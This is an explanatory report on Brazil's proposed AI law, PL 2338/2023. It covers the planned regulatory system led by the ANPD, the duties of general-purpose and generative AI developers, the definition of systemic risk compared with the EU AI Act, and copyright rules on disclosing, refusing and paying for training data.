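# General-purpose and generative AI under Brazil's proposed AI regulation system (SIA)

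## The bill and the regulators it would create

Bill PL 2338/2023 would set general rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in Brazil. It would prohibit some uses, impose duties on those who build or use AI systems, give rights to the people affected, and create a network of public bodies, the SIA, to apply the law. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also pass it. The Chamber postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), and there were no reports of a vote by early December 2026.

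### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

A commission of jurists wrote the first draft. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, used most of it in the bill he introduced in 2023, according to a Senado Federal report of June 2024. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) aimed to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. By December 2024, article 1 also mentioned responsible innovation and competitiveness.

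Senator Eduardo Gomes did most of the rewriting in between as rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's version) of a temporary Senate committee on AI. His *Complementação de voto* lists five substitutes, or complete replacement texts: two in June 2024, one in July, one in November and one on 3 December. In the December text, he removed internet application systems from the list of high-risk uses because he found the earlier wording too generic. He also noted that the preliminary assessment, a developer's or user's own classification of a system's risk, had changed from a general obligation to a good practice.

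According to the Senado Federal's official log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the committee approved Gomes's version on 5 December and the full Senate adopted it on 10 December. Before the Senate adopted it, Gomes had advised against all 31 floor amendments that their sponsors had not withdrawn. According to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*, the vote was symbolic, so the Senate kept no formal count. As a result, press accounts of the vote differ. The log lists four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Congresso em Foco named only the first three, and Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) called the approval unanimous.

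The Senate attached a revised text on 19 December and sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. If the Chamber changes the bill, it returns to the Senate. One speaker in a Senate committee session thought the Chamber was certain to change such a complex text.

Article numbers here are those of the 3 December substitute, which differs from the approved version in at least two places. On 5 December Gomes accepted amendment 157, which allows only separate legislation to regulate online content in ways that may affect free expression. On the floor, senators then adjusted the wording of article 44, which covers a public database of high-risk AI.

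### Risk tiers and AI agents

The tiers depend mainly on what people use a system for. Article 13 prohibits uses of "excessive risk", among them:

- manipulating people's behaviour in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights
- predicting crime from someone's personality or past conduct
- producing child sexual abuse material
- abusive social scoring by public authorities
- autonomous weapons
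- real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with four exceptions for purposes such as finding missing persons.

Article 1 exempts systems used only for national defence, so the weapons ban would probably apply to few military systems. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk purposes, including hiring, student selection, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and border control. These uses stay lawful, but they require an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented analysis of effects on fundamental rights), and the people affected have a right to an explanation and to human review. A system that only performs a narrow processing task, or doesn't influence the decision, is not classed as high-risk. People affected by any other system still have some basic rights, such as the right to know that they are dealing with AI. Regulators could add uses to the high-risk list on any one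 of eleven criteria, after public participation and an analysis of the regulatory impact. The bill has separate rules for general-purpose models, which fit this scheme awkwardly because they have no single use.

The duties fall on three kinds of "AI agent", which article 4 defines:

- A developer builds a system, or commissions one, in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand. It makes no difference whether the system is free.
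- A distributor makes a system available for someone else to use.
- A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. This includes configuring it, maintaining it or supplying it with data.

Under article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, counts as a developer. A hospital that licenses a chatbot for booking appointments and then has it suggest diagnoses would take on a developer's duties, even if it had not trained anything. Three amendments would have removed a change of purpose alone from this rule. Gomes rejected them, arguing that a new purpose can by itself alter the level of risk. This is hard to dispute because the law grades systems by purpose.

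### Who would regulate whom

Article 45 gives the SIA (the National AI Regulation and Governance System) four parts:

- the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, which coordinates the system as its "competent authority"
- the sectoral authorities, federal bodies that already regulate one field, such as health or banking
- the CRIA, a permanent council for regulatory cooperation, which drafts guidelines and brings the regulators together with civil society
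- the CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists for technical and scientific guidance.

A federal decree would name the SIA's members. Article 4 rules out any hierarchy among the regulators, so the ANPD would coordinate the others without authority over them. Companies would have no seats. One amendment would have added three representatives of business confederations, but Gomes rejected it because he saw the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors of society.

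Articles 46 to 48 divide the work between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities. The ANPD issues general rules. With the other members of the SIA, it also writes binding norms on what information about the use of AI systems must be public, how to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and how to report serious incidents. Each sectoral authority writes the specific rules for its own field, supervises companies there and punishes infractions. Its view prevails on technical questions within a regulated market (article 16). So the health regulator would decide which diagnostic tools count as high-risk, within the categories of article 14, while the ANPD would set the general requirements for the assessment that their makers submit. Where powers overlap, the ANPD can sign agreements with other regulators on who does what.

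Article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator" of activities that no other authority regulates, with full power to make rules, supervise and punish. Several senators tried to delete the clause. Two of their amendments described it as an undue concentration of power, partly because article 46 already grants the same powers. Gomes kept both provisions and clarified that the ANPD acts only where an economic activity has no sectoral authority. The text gives this residual role to the ANPD alone, although Brasil de Fato attributes it to the SIA as a whole.

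Companies that build general-purpose models would probably come under the ANPD by this route. This is an inference from how the bill's articles fit together, as none of them provides for it explicitly. Training a large model and selling access to it is not banking, health care or any other activity with an obvious federal regulator of its own, and article 47 covers the development of AI systems as well as their use. Article 33 also supports this reading because it leaves the approval of codes of conduct for general-purpose AI to the ANPD. However, the decree that names the sectoral authorities might include a body with some claim to regulate model development. And once a bank or hospital uses a model, its sector's regulator has authority over that use, so a developer could have to answer questions from several agencies about the same model.

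Under article 49, the ANPD could also carry out or order audits of high-risk systems, and accredit outside institutions to examine data for audits and research, with protection for trade secrets. The competition authority, CADE, could order developers of high-risk systems to open their training, validation and test data when it has concrete signs of an antitrust violation.

### Sanctions, and a fine with an unclear ceiling

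Article 50 has six sanctions:

1. a warning
2. a fine
3. publication of the infraction
4. exclusion from regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) for up to five years
5. suspension of the development, supply or operation of a system, in part or in full, for a time or for good
6. a ban on processing certain databases.

Regulators can combine sanctions after a procedure in which the company may defend itself. They must weigh twelve factors, including good faith, the degree of harm and the offender's economic condition. The minimum sanction for a prohibited use is a fine, plus a suspension of activities if the offender is a company. Public bodies can face any of the sanctions except a fine.

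The last two sanctions could well harm a model developer more than any fine. A suspension can stop a product altogether, and a ban on a database could cover material the developer needs for its next model.

The 3 December wording leaves the maximum fine unclear. It first sets a limit of R$50 million per infraction. An incomplete phrase about private companies follows, and then "ou de até 2%" ("or of up to 2%") of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, net of taxes. The sentence is missing text and can be read in at least three ways. The 2% figure would be R$20 million for a group with Brazilian revenue of R$1 billion, and R$200 million, four times the stated limit, for a group with R$10 billion.

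| Reading of the clause | Maximum fine, revenue of R$1 billion | Maximum fine, revenue of R$10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of revenue, but never more than R$50 million | R$20 million | R$50 million |
| 2% of revenue for companies, with no other ceiling | R$20 million | R$200 million |
| R$50 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The article itself best supports the first reading. It sets the R$50 million limit "in total", and a later paragraph, on fines that put pressure on a company while a case is open, calls it the "total limit". However, the word "or" suggests an alternative, and a separate phrase for companies would be a strange addition if the general ceiling applied to them anyway. The first two readings differ only for companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, where 2% exceeds R$50 million. Under the first, the R$10 billion group would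 risk at most 0.5% of its Brazilian revenue for each infraction. The Chamber received the revised text of 19 December, which would contain any correction the Senate's staff made to the sentence.

All three readings exclude revenue earned abroad, so the 2% would be a small amount for a foreign developer with large worldwide sales but little business in Brazil.

### The executive's companion bill

The SIA also faces a constitutional problem. In Brazil only the president may introduce bills that create executive bodies or reorganise their functions, but a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. A court could therefore strike down the chapter on the SIA for *vício de iniciativa*, a defect in who introduced the bill. According to CGI.br (2026), the committee that steers internet governance in Brazil, this is why the federal government filed its own bill, PL 6237/2025, which the president sent to Congress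 with Message 1.845 of 8 December 2025. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the text of the government's bill for the Brazilian bar institute, along with the ministers' memorandum explaining it.

PL 6237/2025 would keep the name SIA, with "development" added to the full title, but its highest body would be a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. The council would approve the strategic guidelines that the ANPD and the sectoral authorities carry out, and it could require them to open a review of the high-risk list. In the Senate text, the ANPD coordinates the system with no ministers above it. This is the largest difference between the two designs, and the council could weaken the ANPD's independence in practice even though the ANPD's formal powers would stay much the same.

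The two committees would become purely advisory. The CRIA would keep its initials, but its members would come from civil society and business, including companies that use AI and people affected by it. This would give business some of the representation that the Senate's rapporteur had refused. CGI.br welcomed the mixed arrangement and asked for a seat on the CRIA.

Two clauses of the companion bill matter most for developers of general-purpose AI. Article 6 again makes the ANPD the residual regulator, but this time the power explicitly covers AI "models" as well as applications, which strengthens the inference that the ANPD would supervise model developers. Article 8 would let the ANPD and the sectoral authorities designate general-purpose models already on the market as of "material relevance". The bill does not define this category or list its consequences, and it is unclear how it would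 relate to "systemic risk", the term in the Senate text.

PL 6237/2025 can't replace the Senate text, PL 2338/2023. Its fourteen articles grant the power to punish but set no scale of fines and list no prohibited uses, so it depends on the Senate text for most of its substance. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios expected the Chamber to take up the two bills together. No vote on either had been reported by early December.

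The ANPD has meanwhile become a regulatory agency, as Marques Junior notes, and its name has changed from *Autoridade* to *Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. It had already argued for a leading role in AI regulation in *PL 2338* (2024), on the grounds that data protection spans the public and private spheres. A 2025 law on the protection of children online has since added to its duties under the general data protection law of 2018, and AI regulation would add more. The companion bill provides no posts or money for the extra work.

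## What developers of general-purpose and generative AI would have to do

Articles 29 to 33 of the Senate text cover general-purpose and generative AI, whose makers can't foresee every use. Article 4 defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a model trained on large-scale data, can do many different tasks, including some nobody designed it for, and can be built into other products. It defines generative AI as a model made specifically to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. A chatbot such as ChatGPT fits both definitions, while a program that only composes music is generative but would hardly count as general-purpose.

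### Duties that don't depend on systemic risk

Article 29 requires developers to document how they built the system and to make a preliminary assessment of its expected risks, including any systemic risk. For other AI, article 12 treats the assessment only as good practice, though a company that makes one may get credit for it if a regulator later sanctions the company. Pacheco's original bill, available in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required an assessment of every system. Gomes relaxed the rule in November 2024, partly in response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli.

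The assessment must consider the uses that a developer can reasonably expect and apply the bill's risk criteria. However, article 29 mistakenly cites "Section I" of its own chapter as the section on high risk. That section contains only general provisions, and the high-risk rules are in the previous chapter. A regulator could easily correct for this, but a bigger problem is that neither chapter sets any criteria for systemic risk.

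Before releasing a generative AI model commercially, developers must also take measures under article 31 to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. If an SIA body asks for evidence of these measures in a formal administrative case, the developer must supply it. The article has no size threshold, so it covers a start-up's image generator as well as the largest chat models.

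Article 32 covers models that other firms build on, for example through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's model. The developer must cooperate with those firms for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. In December Gomes added the words "to the extent of their participation", which limit what those firms can demand. The bill doesn't specify what the developer must share, and other provisions protect trade secrets.

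Two more duties come from other articles. Article 13 requires all developers to take measures against the use of their systems for prohibited purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. Gomes's November report described the ban on systems for producing such material as covering any system that makes it possible, whatever the developer's intention, which could have outlawed image generators in general. The December text covers only systems that have this purpose, so a general image model would be lawful, but its developer would still have to guard against this use.

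Article 19 would require an identifier in synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or significantly changed. The identifier should let people check whether the content is authentic, or where it came from. Regulations would settle the details. The duty would take account of the state of the art, which matters most for text because hidden marks are easily lost when text is copied. Artistic and entertainment works could carry the identifier in their credits or metadata if they don't risk spreading false information. The ANPD would offer a library of software to help with compliance.

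The article does not make clear whether it applies only to high-risk systems. It appears in the section on those systems, but its wording covers any system that generates synthetic content. It also does not make clear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible, because it places the duty on "the AI system". The developer is usually the only one who can build a mark into the output, but a deployer could remove it.

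### Seven requirements for systems with systemic risk

Article 30 adds seven requirements for systems with systemic risk. The developer must meet them before commercial release.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the general-purpose model | Documentation |
| 2. Document the tests and analyses done to identify and manage foreseeable risks | Documentation, though it presupposes some testing |
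| 3. Document the risks that remain and can't be mitigated | Documentation |
| 4. Use only data collected and processed lawfully, under adequate data governance | Action |
| 5. Publish a summary of the training data | Publication |
| 6. Design the system to use less energy and fewer resources, and to produce less waste | Action |
| 7. Write technical documentation and instructions that other firms can understand | Documentation |

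Only the fourth and sixth requirements directly constrain how a developer builds the model. The fourth is probably the most demanding, because it covers both data protection law and the bill's copyright chapter, and documentation cannot make unlawfully collected data lawful. The sixth depends on "applicable standards" that the article doesn't specify. The training-data summary is separate from the copyright disclosure in article 62.

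The article is weak on safety testing. It requires no minimum set of tests, and a developer need only document what is "appropriate and technically feasible". It also does not forbid releasing a model whose remaining risks are serious. The duty to mitigate risks is in article 31, which covers only generative AI. The developer of a non-generative general-purpose system with systemic risk would have to record the dangers, but would have to reduce them only under article 17's broad duty to keep systems safe and respect people's rights.

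### What counts as systemic risk

Article 4 defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". The bill has no computing threshold, list of models or procedure for designating a model as posing systemic risk. Article 12 lets the ANPD reclassify a system after hearing the company, and the ANPD might try to use that power to make such designations, but the bill doesn't explicitly provide for this.

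The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is much more specific. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, commonly as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters and the same training data would need about 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it.

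| | EU AI Act | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the extra duties | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Potential for significant impact on fundamental rights |
| Who decides | The developer notifies the European Commission, which can also designate models itself | The developer, in its own assessment |
| Evaluation | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Documentation of tests, with no minimum |
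| Mitigation | Required for systemic risks at EU level | Required for generative AI under article 31 |
| Serious incidents | The developer tracks them and reports them to the EU's AI Office | All AI agents report them to a sectoral authority (article 42) |
| Cybersecurity | Required for the model and its physical infrastructure | A general duty to keep systems safe (article 17) |

The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. In Brazil, the duty to report incidents would begin only after a sectoral authority had set the deadline and the criteria for what counts as serious. For a company that only develops models, the ANPD, as residual regulator, would probably have to set both.

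There is a reasonable case for the looser Brazilian definition, because computing power is a poor measure of harm to rights. A small image generator that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates could do more damage than a far larger model that few people use. Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. In his November report, Gomes said he wanted regulators to be able to adapt the classification of high-risk uses, and contrasted this with a European approach he considered precautionary. He cited Draghi (2024), who criticized that approach as disproportionate and static.

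His argument doesn't apply well to systemic risk. The bill gives regulators eleven criteria for high-risk uses and a procedure for adding to the list, but it provides neither for systemic risk. The EU threshold is also less rigid than the criticism suggests, because it is only a presumption. A developer can contest it, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

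Almost any popular chat model could meet the Brazilian definition, because most of them have the *potential* to affect privacy, equality or free expression significantly. The definition has no criterion for how far the harm could spread, although "systemic" would normally imply one. It also omits public security and public health, which the EU definition covers. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would presumably qualify through its effect on the right to life, but the developer would have to work that out itself. Two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions, and article 29 doesn't require either to inform the ANPD.

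The 2023 bill let regulators consider large-scale implementation when deciding whether to list a use as high-risk. It measured scale by the number of people affected, geographical extent, duration and frequency. Gomes removed this criterion in November 2024 on the grounds that most AI systems use large volumes of data, but as the 2023 bill defined it, the criterion did not depend on data volume. It might have helped with a test of systemic risk, for which the number of people a model reaches would have been an obvious starting point.

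### How the ANPD could reduce the duties

Under article 33 the ANPD, with the other SIA bodies, would decide when to simplify or waive the duties in articles 29 to 32, according to the risk and the state of the art. It could use this power to set its own threshold, for example by exempting models below a certain level of computing or number of users from article 30. That would give small developers the certainty that the definition lacks. But article 33 only allows the ANPD to reduce duties, so it couldn't use this power to declare that a particular model has systemic risk.

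The ANPD would also approve codes of conduct and self-regulation for general-purpose AI. Developers could write these codes and use them to demonstrate compliance with article 30. Joining one would be voluntary, but regulators could treat it as a sign of good faith when they set sanctions. Because the bill gives so little detail, the first approved code could in practice determine which tests count as adequate. The largest developers would probably have the most influence over it, because they have the staff to draft it.

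### Both or either, open models and research

Articles 29 and 30 cover systems "of general purpose *and* generative" AI. This probably means systems that are either, although read literally it means systems that are both, which would leave out the music program. Article 30 covered general-purpose AI until Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment 14 extended it to generative AI "also", as Gomes put it when he recorded the amendment's acceptance. If the phrase meant "both", the amendment would have narrowed the article instead. Still, the first of the seven requirements mentions only a general-purpose model, and a developer of a specialised generator could cite that in its defence.

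The bill is also unclear about open-source models. Article 30 applies even if a developer offers its system under a free and open-source licence, yet article 1 requires the SIA to create simplified regimes for "open and free standards and formats", except high-risk ones. A model is not obviously a standard or a format. If the phrase includes models, the SIA could lighten the duties for an open model with systemic risk, because the exception covers only high risk. Article 30 also applies only to release "for commercial purposes", so a university that published a model purely for research might fall outside it, but a company that gave a model away to attract customers would probably still be covered.

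Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, although tests in real conditions must follow the AI law. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright laws also continue to apply. For a commercial developer, the exemption mostly postpones article 30. The company must meet the article's data and energy requirements by the release date, after it has already chosen its data and used much of the energy. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the bill doesn't define "into service". Either way, article 30 would not apply to that model without a commercial release.

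Gomes widened this exemption in November, explaining that the law mainly regulates the use and application of AI. That is hard to fully reconcile with his decision in the same report to reject amendments that would have exempted conception and development altogether. He considered coverage of every phase part of a "delicate and necessary balance". In December he also refused an exemption for AI built for scientific research, because he thought the existing one was already broad.

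A firm that substantially changes a system or alters its purpose becomes its developer, but this rule is also difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The bill doesn't define a substantial modification. Writing instructions for a chatbot looks like the "configuring" that article 4 assigns to deployers, while further training on a firm's own data probably goes beyond it. A change of purpose is even harder to identify when the original system had no single purpose. If the firm inherited every duty of the original developer, it might have to summarise training data it had never seen. Treating the firm as the developer of the new application only would make more sense, but the bill doesn't make that distinction.

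### The contest in the Senate

Senators Mecias de Jesus (Amendments 163 and 164), Izalci Lucas (184) and Laércio Oliveira (198) proposed limiting the duties in these articles to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected all four amendments, saying it was already clear that the text applied to general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk.

That is true only of article 30. Article 29 has to apply to every developer, because developers use its assessment to find out whether there is systemic risk. Article 31 applies to all commercial generative AI, and article 32 to any general-purpose or generative model that other firms build on. The senators were therefore right that many developers would have duties without any finding of high or systemic risk. Gomes's November report was more accurate in calling systemic risk a filter for "specific and additional" obligations.

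A better reason to reject the amendments was that the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know how its customers will use it. A duty limited to high-risk systems could apply only after a hospital or employer had started using the model, too late for the checks that articles 30 and 31 require before release.

Marcos Rogério's amendment 153 would have deleted article 31. Gomes kept the article but accepted another part of the amendment, which removed internet platforms' AI systems from the high-risk list. He thought that the category was too generic and could harm important sectors, and that the law must never be a tool against free expression. Rogério Carvalho, however, wanted the list to include systems that distribute or amplify content on a large scale on platforms that children use. Gomes answered that article 13 already protected minors by banning AI for child sexual abuse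 material. That ban doesn't address Carvalho's concern, because a recommendation system can harm a child with legal content.

Gomes kept risks to information integrity, free expression and democracy among the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. He argued that algorithms that mediate public debate should not filter information unduly. Regulators might have used this criterion to put platforms back on the high-risk list. But amendment 157 mostly ruled this out, because it leaves rules on online content, including those on AI for moderation and recommendation, to separate legislation. A developer of generative AI might also cite the amendment against article 31, which requires such developers to mitigate risks to the integrity of information.

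The Chamber could still change any of these obligations. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the text was still being drafted and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, named as rapporteur in Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026), was responsible for the draft. Until he presented it, developers could plan only around the Senate's text.

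### An example: a foreign chat model that screens job applicants

Suppose a foreign company sells access to a chat model in Brazil through an API, and a Brazilian retailer uses it to read job applications and rank the candidates.

The foreign company is the developer. Its model is both general-purpose and generative, so the company must make the preliminary assessment, which should cover hiring because customers can be expected to try using the model for it. Before release, the company must mitigate foreseeable risks, such as discrimination. It must also take measures against prohibited uses and cooperate with the retailer. At least on the broad reading of article 19, it must ensure that the model's output carries an identifier. If the model has systemic risk, the seven requirements also apply. The company would probably take on the duties of a developer of high-risk AI if it advertised the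 model as a recruitment tool, but the model isn't high-risk just because someone could use it for hiring.

The retailer is the deployer, and article 14 lists the screening of candidates as a high-risk use. The exception for narrow processing tasks might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a common format, but not one that ranks people. The retailer would therefore have to:

- test the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and correct any bias
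- document its tests and the degree of human supervision
- carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which it can combine with a data protection report
- tell applicants that they are dealing with AI
- give them an explanation in simple language, free of charge, and a way to contest the result and obtain human review.

The retailer could ask the foreign company for the information it needs, within the limits of trade secrecy. FIEMG (2025), the federation of industries of Minas Gerais, praised the bill's emphasis on effective human oversight. But the retailer could avoid this requirement if it proved that oversight was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and if it adopted effective alternatives.

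The retailer might also argue that it does not have to do an impact assessment, because Article 25 places that duty on a developer or deployer that puts a system "into circulation on the market" and the retailer only uses the tool internally. The wording gives this argument some support, but a regulator would probably reject it because the same article covers high-risk *use* and hiring is on the high-risk list.

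If the retailer trained the model further on its own past hiring decisions, it would probably become a developer. It could also become one if the foreign company had sold the model only for customer service, since screening applicants would then be a new purpose. The retailer would then have to keep a developer's records and run a developer's safety tests, in addition to its existing duties. The foreign company would still be responsible for the original model.

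## Copyrighted training data: disclosure, refusal and payment

### What the 1998 copyright act already requires

Brazil's copyright act, Law 9.610 of 1998, has no specific rule on AI training, but its general rule covers most of it. Article 29 requires the author's prior and express permission for any use of a work, including full or partial reproduction, as Branco (2025) reminded deputies in *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa*. The uses it lists also include storing a work on a computer and adding it to a database. A developer that downloads novels to build a training set does all three. In *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), the Ministry of Culture's Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais counts at least six violations of the act for each work used without permission.

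The act's exceptions, such as quotation and the copying of short extracts, give developers little help. Brazil has no equivalent of fair use, the flexible defence that AI companies rely on in American courts. Any exception must also pass the "three-step test" of international copyright treaties, which requires it to be limited to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais thinks text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large amounts of data, fails two of the three steps. Developers can reply that copyright doesn't protect ideas or information, and that a model learns patterns rather than passages, but training still starts with copying the work. The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 for copyright infringement and unfair competition,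 and a judgment could show how courts apply the 1998 act to a chatbot.

Copyright entered Brazil's AI bills in 2020 through proposals on data mining, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Regulating AI and Copyright in Brazil* (2024). Provisions on disclosure, refusal and payment followed from April 2024. Gandelman (2026), in *Indicação 76/2026*, reproduces the resulting articles 62 to 66, whose rules match the 3 December substitute. She reports that deputies were discussing whether to delete some or all of these articles, and fears that this would leave rights holders unprotected. However, article 29 of the 1998 copyright act would still require permission before protected works were used for training.

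### Article 62: publishing a summary

Article 62 requires any developer that uses content protected by copyright or related rights (those of performers, record producers and broadcasters) to publish a summary of that content on an easily accessible website. The duty isn't limited to generative AI, so it would also cover a company that trained a fraud detector on newspaper articles.

The article defines development as mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application. The inclusion of "application" could matter a great deal to news publishers, because it might cover a chatbot that looks up their articles while answering a question, even if its model never trained on them.

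Article 30 requires a separate summary, and the EU's AI Act has its own version.

| | Article 62 | Article 30 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Any developer that uses protected content | Developers of systems with systemic risk | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Content | Protected works and recordings, at every stage of development | Training data, protected or not | Training content, protected or not |
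| Detail | Left to a later regulation | Not specified | "Sufficiently detailed", following an official template |

A developer covered by both Brazilian articles could probably meet them with one document. Its usefulness would depend on how much detail the regulation requires. A description such as "books and news from the public web" would not show a novelist whether their work was used, while a list of every work could have billions of entries. Under the EU template, developers name large public datasets and the websites from which they took the most material. According to Schirru, in *Contribuições da EGEDA Brasil para o PL 2338/2023*, a dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public datasets used for one type of data, such as text or images. A dataset that supplied 2% could therefore go unnamed. Schirru, who wrote for a society that collects royalties on audiovisual works, wants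 Brazil to treat the EU's level of detail as a minimum. Branco suggests machine-readable metadata in a common format.

The summary must also respect trade and industrial secrets. A developer could argue that its choice of data is one of its most valuable secrets, and Schirru warns that companies could use secrecy to avoid both disclosure and payment. A composer, for example, can hardly claim payment without knowing that a developer used the song.

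### Article 63: an exception for research

Article 63 lets scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works for research and AI development. They must:

- have lawful access to the works
- have no commercial aims
- use only what they need, without harming the holders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works
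- store copies securely, and only for as long as the work or the checking of results requires
- not display or distribute the works.

A separate clause extends the exception to any public or private body that mines data to combat copyright infringement. A record label could use it to search for pirated songs.

The exception doesn't apply to an institution that is linked to, affiliated with or controlled by a for-profit supplier of AI, or that shares ownership with one. This restriction is meant to stop "data laundering", in which a company has a non-profit body collect works under the exception and then uses the results commercially. Schirru objects that universities often have ties to private firms, and that Brazil's innovation law encourages these ties. He would exclude an institution only if a for-profit supplier of generative AI held a majority stake or had some power over its decisions.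 That would protect ordinary research partnerships, but a company could still pay for a dataset built by a university it doesn't own or control.

Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed a much broader exception in amendment 161. It didn't limit mining to particular kinds of institution, so companies could have used it too. Gomes rejected the amendment. Branco later suggested replacing the ban on commercial aims with a ban on competing with the work's normal exploitation, which would also let some companies use the exception.

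The text doesn't make clear whether an exempt institution must still pay. Under article 64, rights holders can't veto uses that article 63 allows, but article 65, on payment, has no such exception. A court would probably not make a library pay for mining that the law expressly permits. Schirru suggests removing the doubt by adding that the rest of the copyright section doesn't apply to exempt mining.

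### Article 64: the right to refuse

Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their content in AI development wherever the research exception doesn't apply, but it doesn't explain how. A newspaper can put instructions for automated crawlers in a file on its own site, but a songwriter whose recordings are on hundreds of other sites can't add instructions to those sites. Mecias de Jesus's amendment 220 would have let rights holders refuse work by work and by automated means, but the Senate approved the bill without it. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais now proposes a central database of rights holders and their refusals.

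EU law also has an opt-out. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that right, which for online works requires a machine-readable notice. The main difference is that if the holder does nothing, a developer would still have to pay under the Senate text, whereas in the EU it can mine the work for free.

A rights holder's refusal after training doesn't free the company from liability for damages. The article doesn't require the company to delete or retrain the model, and removing one work from a trained model is difficult because the work's influence is spread across the model's parameters. As a sanction, regulators could ban the use of a database, but that power doesn't obviously extend to a model already trained on it.

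It is also unclear whether developers would still need permission in advance. The law firm BMA reads the bill as requiring payment even where the holder has not given prior authorisation, and notes that this departs from the logic of the copyright act. Article 64 supports this reading, since a right to refuse would be largely pointless if developers already had to ask before using a work. But under article 63 research mining is not an infringement, and article 65 has no equivalent provision for paid use. Article 72 also preserves rights under other laws, which would include article 29 of the 1998 act. BMA's reading fits the structure of the section better, but a developer that paid without asking could still be sued for infringement.

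### Article 65: how payment would work

Article 65 requires any AI agent that uses protected content in mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. This duty covers more parties than the duty to publish a summary, which applies only to developers. A deployer that connected a chatbot to an archive of news articles might owe payment without having to disclose anything.

Copyright holders could negotiate through a collecting society under the 1998 act or, without waiting for further regulation, directly with the AI company. Either way, they could choose not to charge. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais expects collective bargaining to predominate, as it does in music streaming, with direct deals limited to companies with large catalogues. It cites OpenAI's and Perplexity's licences with news companies as examples of direct deals.

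The bill sets no tariff, percentage or formula for payment. The amount must be reasonable and proportionate, and must reflect factors such as the size of the AI company and how far its output competes with the original works. A small firm whose program sorts songs by genre should therefore pay less than a large one whose program composes new songs. The list of factors is open, so negotiators could add others. *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill*, from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, mentions how often protected material is used in AI output, a factor the bill's article does not list.

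The bill provides no deadline or arbitrator if talks fail. It refers to Civil Code rules that let a court undo a contract that exploited one side's need or inexperience, or end one that has become excessively burdensome. It also cites the copyright act's rule that courts must interpret copyright contracts narrowly. A writer who signed a print contract in 2005 could use that rule to argue that the publisher never acquired the right to license the book for AI training.

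Payments to individuals could be very small. If developers paid R$100 million, divided equally among 50 million works, the payment would be R$2 per work. A publisher with 500,000 works would receive R$1 million, and a writer with five books would receive R$10. Schirru makes a similar point and adds that licensing favours the owners of large catalogues. He suggests considering a levy on AI subscriptions or a tax on AI companies' revenue instead. Part of the money would go to creators through collecting societies, and part to the open repositories whose material developers use. A levy would avoid the need to trace each work, but payments would be less closely tied to use.

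The money goes to the rights holder, who is not necessarily the author, as Branco points out. A songwriter who has assigned all rights to a music publisher would get only what the contract provides. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais wants to give creators a right to payment that they can't waive or transfer. Some authors deliberately license their works for free, and such a right would be hard to reconcile with their freedom to do so.

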